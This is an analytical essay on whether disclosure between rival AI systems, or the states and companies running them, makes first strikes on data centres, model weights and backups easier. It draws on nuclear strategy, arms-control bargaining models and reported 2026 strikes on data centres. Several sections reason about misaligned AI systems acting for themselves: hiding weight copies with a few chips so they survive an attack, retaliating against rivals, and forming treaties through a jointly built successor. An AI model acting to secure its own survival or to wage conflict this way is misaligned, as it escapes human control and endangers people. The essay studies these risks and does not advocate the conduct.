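# When transparency between AI rivals makes a first strike easier

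## The problem: what AI rivals would disclose and what an attacker could use

Rivals who misjudge each other's strength can end up in a conflict that both would have avoided had they known the facts. One remedy is for each side to disclose what it has and what it intends to do, so that the two can settle without fighting. But a description of a rival's forces is also useful to anyone planning to destroy them. Nuclear strategists have worried about this since the 1950s, and the same problem arises for rival AI systems and for the states and companies that run them.

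Two AI systems with incompatible goals might each run in data centres that the other could damage, without knowing how much hardware the other has. Both would lose a good deal by fighting, so they consider exchanging full accounts of their chips, their backups and their *weights*, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. If the accounts are honest, both systems learn roughly who would win, and the weaker one can concede something instead of fighting. But each also learns which buildings it would have to hit and where the other keeps its last spare copy of its weights, which a surprise attack might well have missed before the exchange.

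### Who the rivals are

Much of the writing on this subject concerns states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to treat a rival's bid for dominance through AI as a national emergency, and to sabotage it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The attacks they describe escalate from espionage and covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres and power plants. Data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine have already been attacked, according to *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026).

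The rivals could also be AI systems acting for themselves. A *misaligned* system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why very capable AI systems would ever fight when some settlement would leave all of them better off. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks the same question about conflict between AI systems and people.

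The two cases rest on different evidence. The arms control record and the attacks on data centres concern governments and companies. For AI systems acting on their own behalf, there is mostly theory. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, for example, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) model computer agents that can inspect each other, an ability they did not think existing systems had. Some of the evidence about governments and companies also applies to AI systems, since a missile wrecks a data centre whoever is running it, but evidence about which promises governments make and keep applies much less well.

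### First strikes and crisis stability

*Compute* means the chips on which developers train and run models, and the data centres that house and power those chips. A *backup* is a stored copy of a system's weights that someone could use to restore the system if it were destroyed. A *counterforce strike* is a physical or digital attack on a rival's means of fighting back, which here are its compute, weights and backups. It is a *first strike* if the attacker launches it before the rival has attacked, hoping to leave the rival unable to retaliate. A rival has a *second-strike capability* if it could absorb a first strike and still retaliate.

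These terms and the idea that connects them come from nuclear strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the idea with a gunfight in the Old West. A revolver let either man kill the other, but it did not ensure that both would die. Whoever shot first lived, so each had a reason to hurry. That reason would disappear if both men could count on living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) concluded that a balance between armed rivals is stable only if a first strike by either would leave the other able to hit back.

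Strategists say there is *crisis stability* when neither side gains by striking first. In *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, Kurita names this as one of two conditions for stability between nuclear powers. The other is that neither side has any incentive to build more nuclear arms.

Without crisis stability, fear alone may start a war. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could reason themselves into one. If one side fears an attack, the other side, knowing this, worries that it will strike early and so has a reason to strike even earlier. Information that improves a first strike's odds of success strengthens this cycle, even if neither side initially wanted a war.

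Raw totals are a poor guide to stability. In Schelling's example, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, because about 200 would be left either way. Like the side with 2,000 bombers, an AI rival with a million chips in three known buildings could lose most of them in an attack.

### Five things a disclosure can reveal

People use the word "transparency" for several kinds of information that differ a great deal in how much they help an attacker.

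| What the rival learns | AI example | Missile example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Whether a system, or the government running it, is planning an attack | Whether crews are preparing missiles for launch |
| Total capability | How many AI chips a state owns | How many missiles it owns |
| Compliance with an agreement | Whether a site is training a model that a treaty forbids | Whether a base holds a type of missile that a treaty forbids |
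| Location | Which buildings hold the chips and the backups | Where the silos are, or where a missile submarine is patrolling |
| Weak points | A cooling plant whose failure would halt a data centre, or a flaw in its software | A fault that stops silo doors from opening |

Location and weak points are *target information*, meaning knowledge that makes an attack more effective. The other three kinds need not be. A state can practise *aggregate disclosure*, giving the total number of its chips or missiles without saying where each one is. But even a total has some use to an attacker, because someone who knows there are only three backups can stop looking after finding the third.

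Rivals can sometimes agree to disclose locations. Under the stricter treaties between Washington and Moscow, the two governments reported the numbers, types and locations of the weapons the treaties limited, and let inspectors check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites this as a reason to think that states could also agree to declare their data centres. How far the precedent applies depends on what stays hidden after a declaration. A list of naval bases doesn't reveal where the submarines are on a particular night, but a data centre's address reveals where its chips are at any time.

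Information about weak points goes out of date faster than information about locations. Schelling recalls that hurricane winds once immobilised a very large share of the B-36 bombers on which the United States then relied for retaliation. A rival with inspectors on the airfields that week would have known it had a few days in which to attack, while knowing only that such things happen would have been of little use. Schelling thought both sides were better off not knowing too much about each other's occasional weaknesses.

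The same instrument can also provide several kinds of information at once. A reconnaissance satellite may warn a defender that an attack is coming or show an attacker where to aim. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) argues that whether to ban such satellites depends on which use will dominate, and he expected the answer to change with the technology.

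### The argument in four steps

The case against disclosure runs as follows, with the section that tests each step.

1. Rivals who cannot see each other's strength or plans may race or fight, so disclosure is useful. See "When proving strength also reveals a weak point".
2. What they must disclose comes bundled with target information. See the same section for the theory and "What happened when rivals were asked to open their sites" for the history.
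3. Target information makes a first strike likelier to succeed. See "What an attacker gains from knowing where weights, compute and backups are".
4. The rival that receives the information cannot bind itself not to use it. See "Why the side that receives the information may be unable to promise restraint".

Step 1 follows from a standard model of war as failed bargaining, which Goldstein applies to AI. Two sides dispute a pot of resources. War gives the winner everything, less whatever the fighting destroys. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each, and both prefer any split that gives them more than that. But if each side believes its own chance is 75 per cent, war looks worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the pot to each. Their minimum demands then add up to 1.2 pots, and no split can satisfy both. Honest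 accounts of strength would make the two estimates consistent again.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual deterrence through the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI projects and has the means to sabotage them. But Goldstein points out that a side that expects its rival to grow much stronger may attack early even when both know the present balance of power exactly.

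Step 2 is a claim about methods of inspection, and better methods could make it false. Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. This risk is central to what Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the transparency–security trade-off. A new kind of inspection might show whether the weapons are there without revealing how to attack the base. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, as a speculative idea, that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility is complying. The three sections on designs, starting with "Proving how many without showing where", cover the main attempts at this kind of inspection.

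Target information may help an attacker without making war more likely. Advocates of mutual sabotage want AI projects to stay vulnerable because they think the vulnerability deters governments from racing for dominance. They add that a state that can tell a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers has less reason to hit both. The worry behind step 3 applies only where the strike would also remove the victim's ability to retaliate, because the attacker would then have little to fear from going first.

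Step 4 concerns what happens after a disclosure, which cannot be taken back. A promise of restraint made beforehand has to hold just when breaking it has become profitable. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats this as a general obstacle to sharing private information, and a more serious one among AI agents, which can process and exploit what they learn at scale. AI systems might have a way around this obstacle that governments lack. Clifton describes how two of them could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If that worked, step 4 would fail for those systems but still hold for states. Clifton also warns that the ability to start a destructive conflict may arrive well before the ability to build such a successor.

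### How AI rivals differ from nuclear ones

The most obvious difference between AI systems and missiles is that a model's weights can be copied. Even missiles were harder to eliminate in larger numbers. Schelling supposed that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's, and that the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate. To prevent retaliation, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800, so the number it needs grows faster than the defender's arsenal. Copying a file costs far less than building another missile, and a single surviving backup may be enough to restore a system. In this respect, an AI rival ought to be harder to disarm than a nuclear one.

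Relying on backups has two drawbacks. The first is that a backup can do nothing without compute, which is bulky, expensive and mostly concentrated in large data centres. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, above-ground sites cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building underground could take three to five times as long. Satellites can also spot large sites easily, so disclosing a big data centre's address may give a rival little new information. Disclosures about what runs inside and where the backups are kept are more likely to be a concern. The second drawback is that a rival could steal any of the backups, and stealing a model makes the rival stronger in a way that destroying a missile does not.

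Goldstein notes that AI systems may also have no civilians, cities or territory to threaten. Schelling likened nuclear deterrence to an exchange of hostages, in which each side holds the other's cities at risk. He regarded a weapon that can only hurt people as deeply defensive, because it cannot disarm anybody and so gives its owner no reason to shoot first. If an AI system has no population or territory, the obvious way to punish it is to destroy its compute and its copies, which are also its means of fighting back. Any weapon that could deter it could then also disarm it, so there would be no purely defensive weapon of the kind Schelling described. That would change if the system cared about something else that a rival could threaten.

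States are less exposed, because a government that lost every data centre would still have its armed forces and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. The four-step argument is therefore strongest for AI systems acting on their own behalf, which is also the case with the least evidence.

Finally, the attack may be digital. Dispersal protects missiles because a warhead that hits one silo leaves the next one standing. It does less for copies of the same software, since an attacker who learns of a flaw in one copy has probably learned of it in all of them. Digital sabotage can also be mistaken for an accident. *Superintelligence Strategy* observes that training runs are already unpredictable, which makes it easier to hide attacks that corrupt data or degrade hardware. A victim that cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary fault, or cannot tell which rival was responsible, has nobody to retaliate against,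 so a second-strike capability does not deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. Unlike the owner of a silo, however, the defender can repair a software flaw once it knows about it, which makes the rival's knowledge of that flaw useless.

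## What an attacker gains from knowing where weights, compute and backups are

Step 3 of the argument is that information about targets helps a first strike. How much it helps depends on how many targets the attacker has to destroy, how many places could hold them and how many weapons the attacker has. Schelling's missile calculations assumed that the attacker already knew where every missile was, but an attacker might not know where the copies of an AI system's weights are until a disclosure reveals it.

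### Five copies among a hundred sites

Suppose a rival keeps five copies of a system's weights, each at a different site, and 100 sites could hold one. The attacker can make 20 strikes, and a strike on a site with a copy has a 90 per cent chance of destroying that copy. The attacker wants to destroy all five, because one surviving copy could be enough to restore the system.

An attacker with no idea where the copies are does best to hit 20 different sites once each. The chance that the first copy is at one of those sites is 20/100. If it is, the chance that the second copy is at one of the other 19 is 19/99, and so on down to 16/96 for the fifth. All five strikes that find a copy must also work, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The chance of destroying everything is therefore

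(20/100 × 19/99 × 18/98 × 17/97 × 16/96) × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.00012,

or about 1 in 8,200.

With the five addresses, the attacker can send four strikes to each, or 20 in all. A copy then survives only if all four fail, which has a probability of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so the chance of destroying all five is (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.9995. To reach the same odds without the addresses, the attacker would have to send four strikes to each of the 100 sites, or 400 in all, which is twenty times as many.

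For N sites, k copies, m strikes and a reliability of r, the two formulas are:

- Blind: [m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1)] ÷ [N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1)] × rᵏ
- Addresses known: [1 − (1 − r)^(m/k)]ᵏ, if the strikes divide evenly among the copies

Changing only the number of copies gives these results:

| Copies | Chance of destroying all, blind | Chance of destroying all, addresses known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | over 99.99% |
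| 2 | 3.1% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.5% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.012% | 99.95% |
| 10 | about 1 in 270 million | 90% |
| 20 | practically zero | 12% |
| 21 or more | zero | zero |

Secrecy protects a defender with three or five copies almost completely, so losing it is disastrous. A defender with more copies than the attacker has strikes could publish every address and still have one left. Between those extremes, the effect of losing secrecy depends on how sure of success the attacker needs to be. Suppose retaliation after a failed attack would harm the attacker a hundred times as much as success would benefit it. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Five copies at known addresses would not deter this attacker, but ten would.

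A disclosure can help an attacker even if it doesn't give the location of any copy. Suppose inspectors certify that 80 of the 100 sites hold no weights. The attacker can then send one strike to each of the remaining 20, and its chance of destroying all five copies rises from 0.012 per cent to 59 per cent. If the inspectors clear only 50 sites, the chance is 0.4 per cent. The later inspections in such a programme would therefore increase the danger to the defender far more than the early ones, although each reveals the same kind of fact.

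Withholding even one address greatly reduces the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker knows where four of the five copies are, its best plan is to send two strikes to each of those and spread the other twelve over the 96 sites it knows nothing about. That works about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 99.95 per cent when it has the full list. A declaration that is honest about almost everything can therefore be fairly safe for the side making it, although the rival will want to know about the missing copy more than any of the others.

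Knowing a site's weak points can make each strike more reliable. This matters little if strikes already work 90 per cent of the time, but against a deeply buried site each strike might work only 30 per cent of the time. Four strikes on each of five such sites would then destroy all the copies in about 25 per cent of cases. If the attacker learned enough about the ventilation or the power supply to raise the reliability of each strike to 90 per cent, the same number of strikes would almost certainly destroy every copy. Disclosing the plans of a hardened site is therefore more dangerous than disclosing those of a flimsy one.

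All these calculations assume that the strikes succeed or fail independently and that the copies stay where they are. Both assumptions can be wrong. A shared software flaw could expose every networked copy, and if the defender moves the copies after declaring them, the attacker's list is out of date.

### Weights are easy to copy and compute is hard to replace

Model weights can be small enough to move or copy quickly. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights for anyone to download, so their size is public. The largest of these models now have around a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, and many developers use more compact formats that need half of that or less. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive and take about 27 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

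For a published model, step 3 hardly applies to the weights, since nobody could track down every download. A model that a company serves worldwide is also hard to eliminate, because each group of machines running it has to hold the weights in memory. The example with five copies fits a secret model better, because its owner has a reason to keep few copies. Each extra one gives thieves another chance to steal the model.

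Data centres are large targets that cannot be moved out of danger, and rebuilding them takes a lot of money and labour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* puts their historical average size at about 100,000 square feet, and the sites that train the most advanced models can be much bigger. Stargate UAE, a campus near Abu Dhabi planned for the American company OpenAI and its partners, was to cover ten square miles. In CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), an insurance executive says that owners can do little to harden data centres against bombs and drones, and describes them as essentially giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment.

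Weights are useless without compute, so an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation can target whichever is easier to destroy. Even five perfectly hidden backups of the weights do not help on the day of an attack if every chip that could run them is in three well-known buildings.

Running one copy takes little compute, though. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 2 terabytes of chip memory. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, has up to 80 gigabytes, so 25 of them would be barely enough to hold the weights, and four servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for running the model. Those servers could fit in the back room of an office, and together they draw about 26 kilowatts at full load, roughly the average consumption of twenty American homes.

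They could not do much work, however. Four servers might keep a few tasks going at once, while training a successor or running many copies takes thousands of chips. A few tasks may still be enough to harm the attacker if the surviving AI has access to weapons or can break into the attacker's networks. But if its strength lay in doing the work of a million engineers, it has lost nearly all of it.

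A backup stored without chips is less useful just after an attack than one stored with them, but perhaps just as useful a year later. Its owner can buy or rent new hardware and restore the model without paying to train it again. An attacker that wants to eliminate a rival permanently therefore has to find the backups, while one that wants only a few months' lead can ignore them. Renting may be slow after a large attack, when other victims want the same chips. Even without such an attack, the head of one Amazon partner firm complained in 2026 that compute was scarce.

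A copy of the weights with a small, working set of chips is the combination most worth hiding. It is an AI system's closest equivalent to a nuclear-armed submarine at sea, which can survive a first strike because it is hard to find.

### What the attacks of 2026 destroyed

These comparisons were hypothetical until 2026. According to CNN, data centres had only been attacked digitally before this year. Physical attacks began in the first days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf were disrupted for more than 24 hours.

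AWS divides each of its regions into *availability zones*, groups of data centres kept far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. The drones damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage. About six months later, AWS said it could not restore anything that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach and copy.

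Bahrain is the more worrying case for anyone relying on several copies, because the damage spanned more than one zone and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Customers who had spread their files across Bahrain's zones but kept no copies elsewhere lost them. Separate zones protect against accidents, which rarely strike several places in the same week. An enemy can choose to hit every zone, so five copies in one region may give only about as much protection as one or two.

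Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, within a week. They struck Sasovo on the night of 7 October, Kaluga the next night and Vladimir on the night of 10 October. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, including the most powerful one publicly disclosed in Russia, and Vladimir housed the third. All three train AI models and run on A100 chips, which are hard for Russia to replace because of export controls and shortages.

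Accounts of what happened to those chips conflict. Four specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) believed that Yandex's computing capacity was seriously damaged. They reasoned that the buildings were cooled with outside air, which could have carried soot into the electronics even if a fire never reached the racks. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing the chips to take years.

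Eleven days later Yandex announced that none of the three supercomputers had been damaged and that it had moved all of them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex had customers and investors to reassure, but its account is probably the better guide to whether the chips survived, because it had direct access to the machines and the specialists were inferring damage from the type of cooling. Even if the chips survived, the attack may have kept the machines offline. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes Yandex on what they would do "once brought back online", so they were still out of use on 26 October, more than two weeks after the last of the three strikes.

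If Yandex is right, the chips in a data centre can be moved out of the building. An attacker who hits a site without destroying the racks therefore gives the owner a chance to relocate them. In the statement that Meduza quoted, Yandex mentioned "new computing sites" without giving their addresses. Ukraine's drone crews would have had little interest in those addresses before October, but anyone who wanted to destroy the surviving chips would now need them.

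Other equipment did not survive. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who said replacements could take up to six months to arrive. Yandex eventually restored access to 97.16 per cent of the data in its cloud. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the remainder at roughly 100,000 terabytes, enough to hold 50,000 copies of a 2-terabyte model. Only customers who had not used Yandex's backup tools lost data.

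In the UAE, Bahrain and Russia, then, files with a copy elsewhere mostly survived, while hardware was out of action for weeks or months. This matches the contrast between weights and compute. But nobody was trying to find the backups. A drone crew sent to knock out a payment system has no reason to look for the spare copy in another city, so the survival of nearly all backed-up data is little evidence of how backups would fare against an enemy that wanted to destroy all of them and had a list of their locations.

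None of the attackers was trying to eliminate a rival AI. Iran wanted to cause economic pain, according to CNN, and said it attacked the Bahrain site again in July because of Amazon's work for American military intelligence. President Zelensky described Ukraine's attack on Sasovo as a response in kind to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations expected the attack to have almost no effect on the global AI race, in which Russia was already years behind.

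Ukraine still had a second-strike capability after Russia bombed Ukrainian data centres, because the drones it used to retaliate had survived. The United States likewise attacked an Iranian data centre after Iran had attacked several in the Gulf. An AI system with no armed forces of its own could not have retaliated in this way.

### What a rival can find without being told

Iran and Ukraine found their targets without any declaration from the owners. Large data centres are hard to hide, largely because they use so much electricity. Stargate UAE's first stage is a 1-gigawatt site, which needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Power lines and substations on that scale are visible from orbit. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so the operator also needs long rows of chillers or fans, which an analyst can count to estimate the site's power use.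 Infrared images can help show whether the site is running.

Much of the rest can be found in documents. Builders apply for planning permission, grid connections and permits for backup generators, and commercial data centres advertise their addresses to attract customers. A 2023 European Union directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to publish each site's municipality, floor area and installed power, with an exception for trade secrets. Companies also publicise their machines for prestige. In 2021, Yandex's largest supercomputer ranked 19th on a public list of the world's 500 most powerful.

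Iran used a video to show how little concealment achieves. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released it on 3 April 2026, threatening to destroy Stargate UAE if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants. The video shows the site in Google Maps, under the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The Next Web (2026) describes that image as blurred, while Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) describes what looks like empty desert. The video then switches to a night-vision view of the whole campus.

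If the map did show empty desert, the image may have been older than the buildings. Either way, the companies had widely publicised the project, so the general had not uncovered a secret. The video shows that Iran had a recent picture of the site, but an attacker also needs to be able to reach it. After a month of war, Iran had still not attacked the campus, and Tom's Hardware wondered whether it could get through the Gulf states' defences.

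Even deliberate blurring does little to hide a site from a government. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear weapons, noticed that Google Earth had begun to obscure military sites in South Korea. One was a golf course that houses an American missile defence battery, where Google had blurred images going back to 1985. But two American satellite companies, Planet Labs and Vantor, had recent sharp pictures of the same golf course (Federation of American Scientists, *Now You Don't*, 2026).

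Such companies can also restrict their images, and many did during the war with Iran to keep them from being used for targeting, according to the German broadcaster DW. This hampers journalists and poorer armed groups more than it hampers a government that has its own satellites or can get images from a partner. Russia, for example, gave Iran satellite imagery of American forces during the war. Two rivals capable of building advanced AI would presumably be at least as well equipped.

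### What disclosure would add

Keeping a huge site's address secret therefore gives almost no protection. A well-equipped rival would learn almost nothing new about the site's location from a formal declaration, such as some arms control treaties have required for missile bases (see "What happened when rivals were asked to open their sites"). The declaration might save an analyst some work and correct a few mistakes. In the arithmetic above, the attacker already has these addresses, so the defender is in the right-hand column of the table whatever it discloses.

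From above, a hall that trains a secret model looks much like one that serves customers. Andrew Reddie, who teaches public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres "don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" A declaration could provide that label. The strike arithmetic also treats each site as a single target, but a ten-square-mile campus contains many buildings. An attacker with 20 drones would want to know which building holds the chips that matter, which one supplies their power and whether the weights are in the same hall as the chips.

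*How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026), from the investigative group Bellingcat, examines what such labels reveal about four American bases that Iran had attacked. None of the bases was secret, but Google Maps also labelled individual buildings inside them, including headquarters, sleeping quarters and fuel points. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, Iranian strikes destroyed the main headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility, all of which were labelled. Reviews of the gym indicated when it was busiest.

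Experts told Vandermeersch that the labels could have helped Iran choose its targets, but warned that Iran had other sources of intelligence, including Russia. The overlap between labelled and destroyed buildings therefore does not prove that anyone in Iran used the map, though it does show how much a label can add to an address that everyone already has. Vandermeersch confirmed that the headquarters label was accurate by comparing the flagpoles and layout with a photograph that the American military had published. An inspector's report on a data centre would normally identify each building's purpose, with better evidence than a map label.

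Outsiders can sometimes learn what a site contains even without a disclosure. Within days of the October attacks, the Russian science outlet T-invariant could name the supercomputers at Sasovo and Vladimir. It is unclear whether Ukraine chose those sites for their AI hardware, since it also hit Kaluga, which housed none of the three machines. A company that boasts about a supercomputer reveals part of what an inspection would. Governments running secret projects are likely to be more careful.

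Weak points are the most useful to an attacker and often the hardest to see from outside. Yandex, for example, had publicly described its use of outside air for cooling. A reader could have worked out from the description that a fire next to the air intakes might ruin electronics it never touched. Yandex says this did not happen to the supercomputers, so the weakness may have been smaller than the specialists thought, or the filters may have worked. An attacker with access to the maintenance records would not have had to guess how serious the weakness was. From such records, an attacker could also learn which transformer has no spare and how long the generators can run, which satellite pictures don't show.

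Disclosure helps an attacker most with small sites and backups. The four servers described earlier use about one forty-thousandth of the power of a 1-gigawatt campus. In a city, their heat would not stand out from that of thousands of shops and offices. A drive in a safe uses no power. The example's assumption of 100 possible sites therefore favors the attacker. If there were 10,000, an attacker without the five addresses would need 40,000 strikes to match the odds of one who had them. An attacker might still find a backup through a spy or a careless employee, but not through more overhead surveillance. States have used the same principle to hide missiles among many shelters (see "Proving how many without showing where").

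Owners of large sites are now moving towards smaller ones. The UAE is revising its plans for Stargate, a 5-gigawatt project, because of the war, according to six people cited in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It intends to replace the single campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites, according to Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Each of these may still use hundreds of megawatts, in which case satellites will find them as easily as before. But if an operator spreads its chips over sites too small to stand out, a rival would gain more from a list of their addresses. If the operator also relies on thick walls to protect the chips, the rival would gain more from the building plans too.

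## Why the side that receives the information may be unable to promise restraint

Step 4 of the argument is that a rival who receives target information cannot make a binding promise not to use it. Coe and Vaynman modeled this problem mathematically for arms control in general. In the model, the monitoring side may sincerely intend to keep an agreement when it signs, then find after a few inspections that it would gain more by attacking than by complying. The other side foresees this and refuses inspections.

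### How the model works

Rival A, which does the monitoring, and rival B, which could arm, bargain over something both want, such as influence over a region. In each period A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. B chooses whether to be open to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in arming. For AI rivals, arming could mean training a model that an agreement forbids. Besides invasion, Coe and Vaynman count limited strikes, sanctions, plots against B's government and an arms race as conflict. A could use any of these to protect its position, at some loss to itself.

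Investing costs B a little and has some chance of succeeding within the period. If it succeeds, everyone can see that it has, and B is stronger from then on. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, and the probability depends on whether B earlier chose to be open or closed. If B chose to be closed, A has only its own spies, intercepted messages and satellites. If B chose to be open, it also admits inspectors, permits overflights or hands over reports, which makes detection more likely. But the inspectors may also identify targets, so openness can raise A's expected value from a conflict and lower B's.

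Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. It stays closed because A would exploit whatever it learned, either by attacking or by offering B less. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that B is not trying to hide its arming, since A already knows that B will arm. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq obstructed inspectors for a similar reason (see "What happened when rivals were asked to open their sites").

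### What a deal has to satisfy

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. The *transparency requirement* is that A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B prefers to comply. If A's own intelligence gathering already meets this requirement, B can stay closed. Otherwise B has to let A monitor it, and the deal must also meet the *security requirement* that monitoring not improve A's prospects in a conflict so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal.

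The table defines the quantities involved, in simpler letters than the paper's, and gives each a value for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: the worth today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.9 |
| T | Total value in dispute over all periods, 1 ÷ (1 − δ) | 10 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment succeeds | 0.3 |
| k | Cost to B of investing for one period | 0.1 |
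| a₀, b₀ | What A and B get if there is no deal | 6 and 2 |
| a₁, b₁ | What A and B get from a conflict while B is open | Depends on what A learns |
| b₂ | What B gets from a conflict once it has armed | 8 |
| τ | Chance that A detects a failed investment while B is open | Depends on the monitoring |

According to Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3, a deal with open monitoring exists if and only if two inequalities hold:

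- Transparency: δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)](T − aₚ − bₚ) ≥ δλ(b₂ − bₚ) − k
- Security: 1 + δa₁ − k + δ[λb₂ + (1 − λ)b₀] ≤ T

The payoffs to A and B after A catches B cheating are aₚ and bₚ. If monitoring has made attacking an open B better for A than having no deal (a₁ > a₀), these equal a₁ and b₁. Otherwise, they equal a₀ and b₀.

The left side of the first inequality is the most B can expect to lose by cheating for one period, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. A deal saves the two sides some value, which A can use to reward B. B loses that reward if A catches B cheating, or if B's arming succeeds and becomes public.

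The second inequality adds up the minimum each side would accept. A wants at least what it could get by attacking with the information it now has, and B wants at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The 1 is the payoff for the current period. If the sum exceeds T, no division can satisfy both sides.

### A worked example

With the numbers in the table, A attacks immediately if there is no deal. If A tolerated the arming instead, B could expect about 5.6 and A about 4.2 at most. Attacking gives A 6 and B 2, and destroys the other 2 of the total, which a deal could save.

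Suppose first that openness has no effect on a conflict. By cheating for one period, B can expect to gain 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 2) − 0.1 = 1.52. The most it can expect to lose is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 2, where τ is A's chance of detecting a failed attempt. To deter B, τ must be at least about 0.78, the point at which the loss matches the gain.

The left side of the security requirement is 1 + 0.9a₁ − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2), or 4.32 + 0.9a₁. It is at most 10 only if a₁ is no more than about 6.31. Monitoring can therefore raise A's value from attacking by about 5 per cent, from 6 to 6.31, before the deal collapses.

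That is a narrow margin. In the earlier example of five copies among 100 sites, the list of addresses raised the attack's chance of success from almost zero to near certainty. If most of what A stood to gain from a conflict depended on destroying those copies, a full list would far exceed the limit.

The required chance of detection also rises above 78 per cent once openness affects the conflict. If openness lets A do better by attacking, A needs a larger share to keep the deal, which leaves less to reward B for complying. If monitoring moves 0.31 from B's conflict value to A's, the required chance of detection rises to 84 per cent. If monitoring adds 0.31 to A's value without harming B, it rises to 100 per cent, because the deal then saves the two sides less in total.

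To see how the window closes, suppose A can detect 40 per cent of attempts on its own, and each further 10 percentage points of detection shifts a fixed amount of conflict value from B to A.

| Value moved per 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that A would not exploit | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.03 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
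| 0.06 | 83% | 92% | Yes |
| 0.07 | 84% | 84% | Only at 84% |
| 0.08 | 86% | 79% | No |
| 0.10 | 88% | 71% | No |

A small increase in how much the inspectors reveal, from 0.06 to 0.08, makes a workable agreement impossible, even though neither side has become more aggressive or less honest between those two rows.

The top row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's Corollary 2. If openness has no effect on a conflict, a deal always exists, and it never requires perfect detection. They stress that this holds however tempting it is to cheat, because B can always admit more inspectors at no risk to itself. Secrecy alone therefore can't explain why rivals fail to agree.

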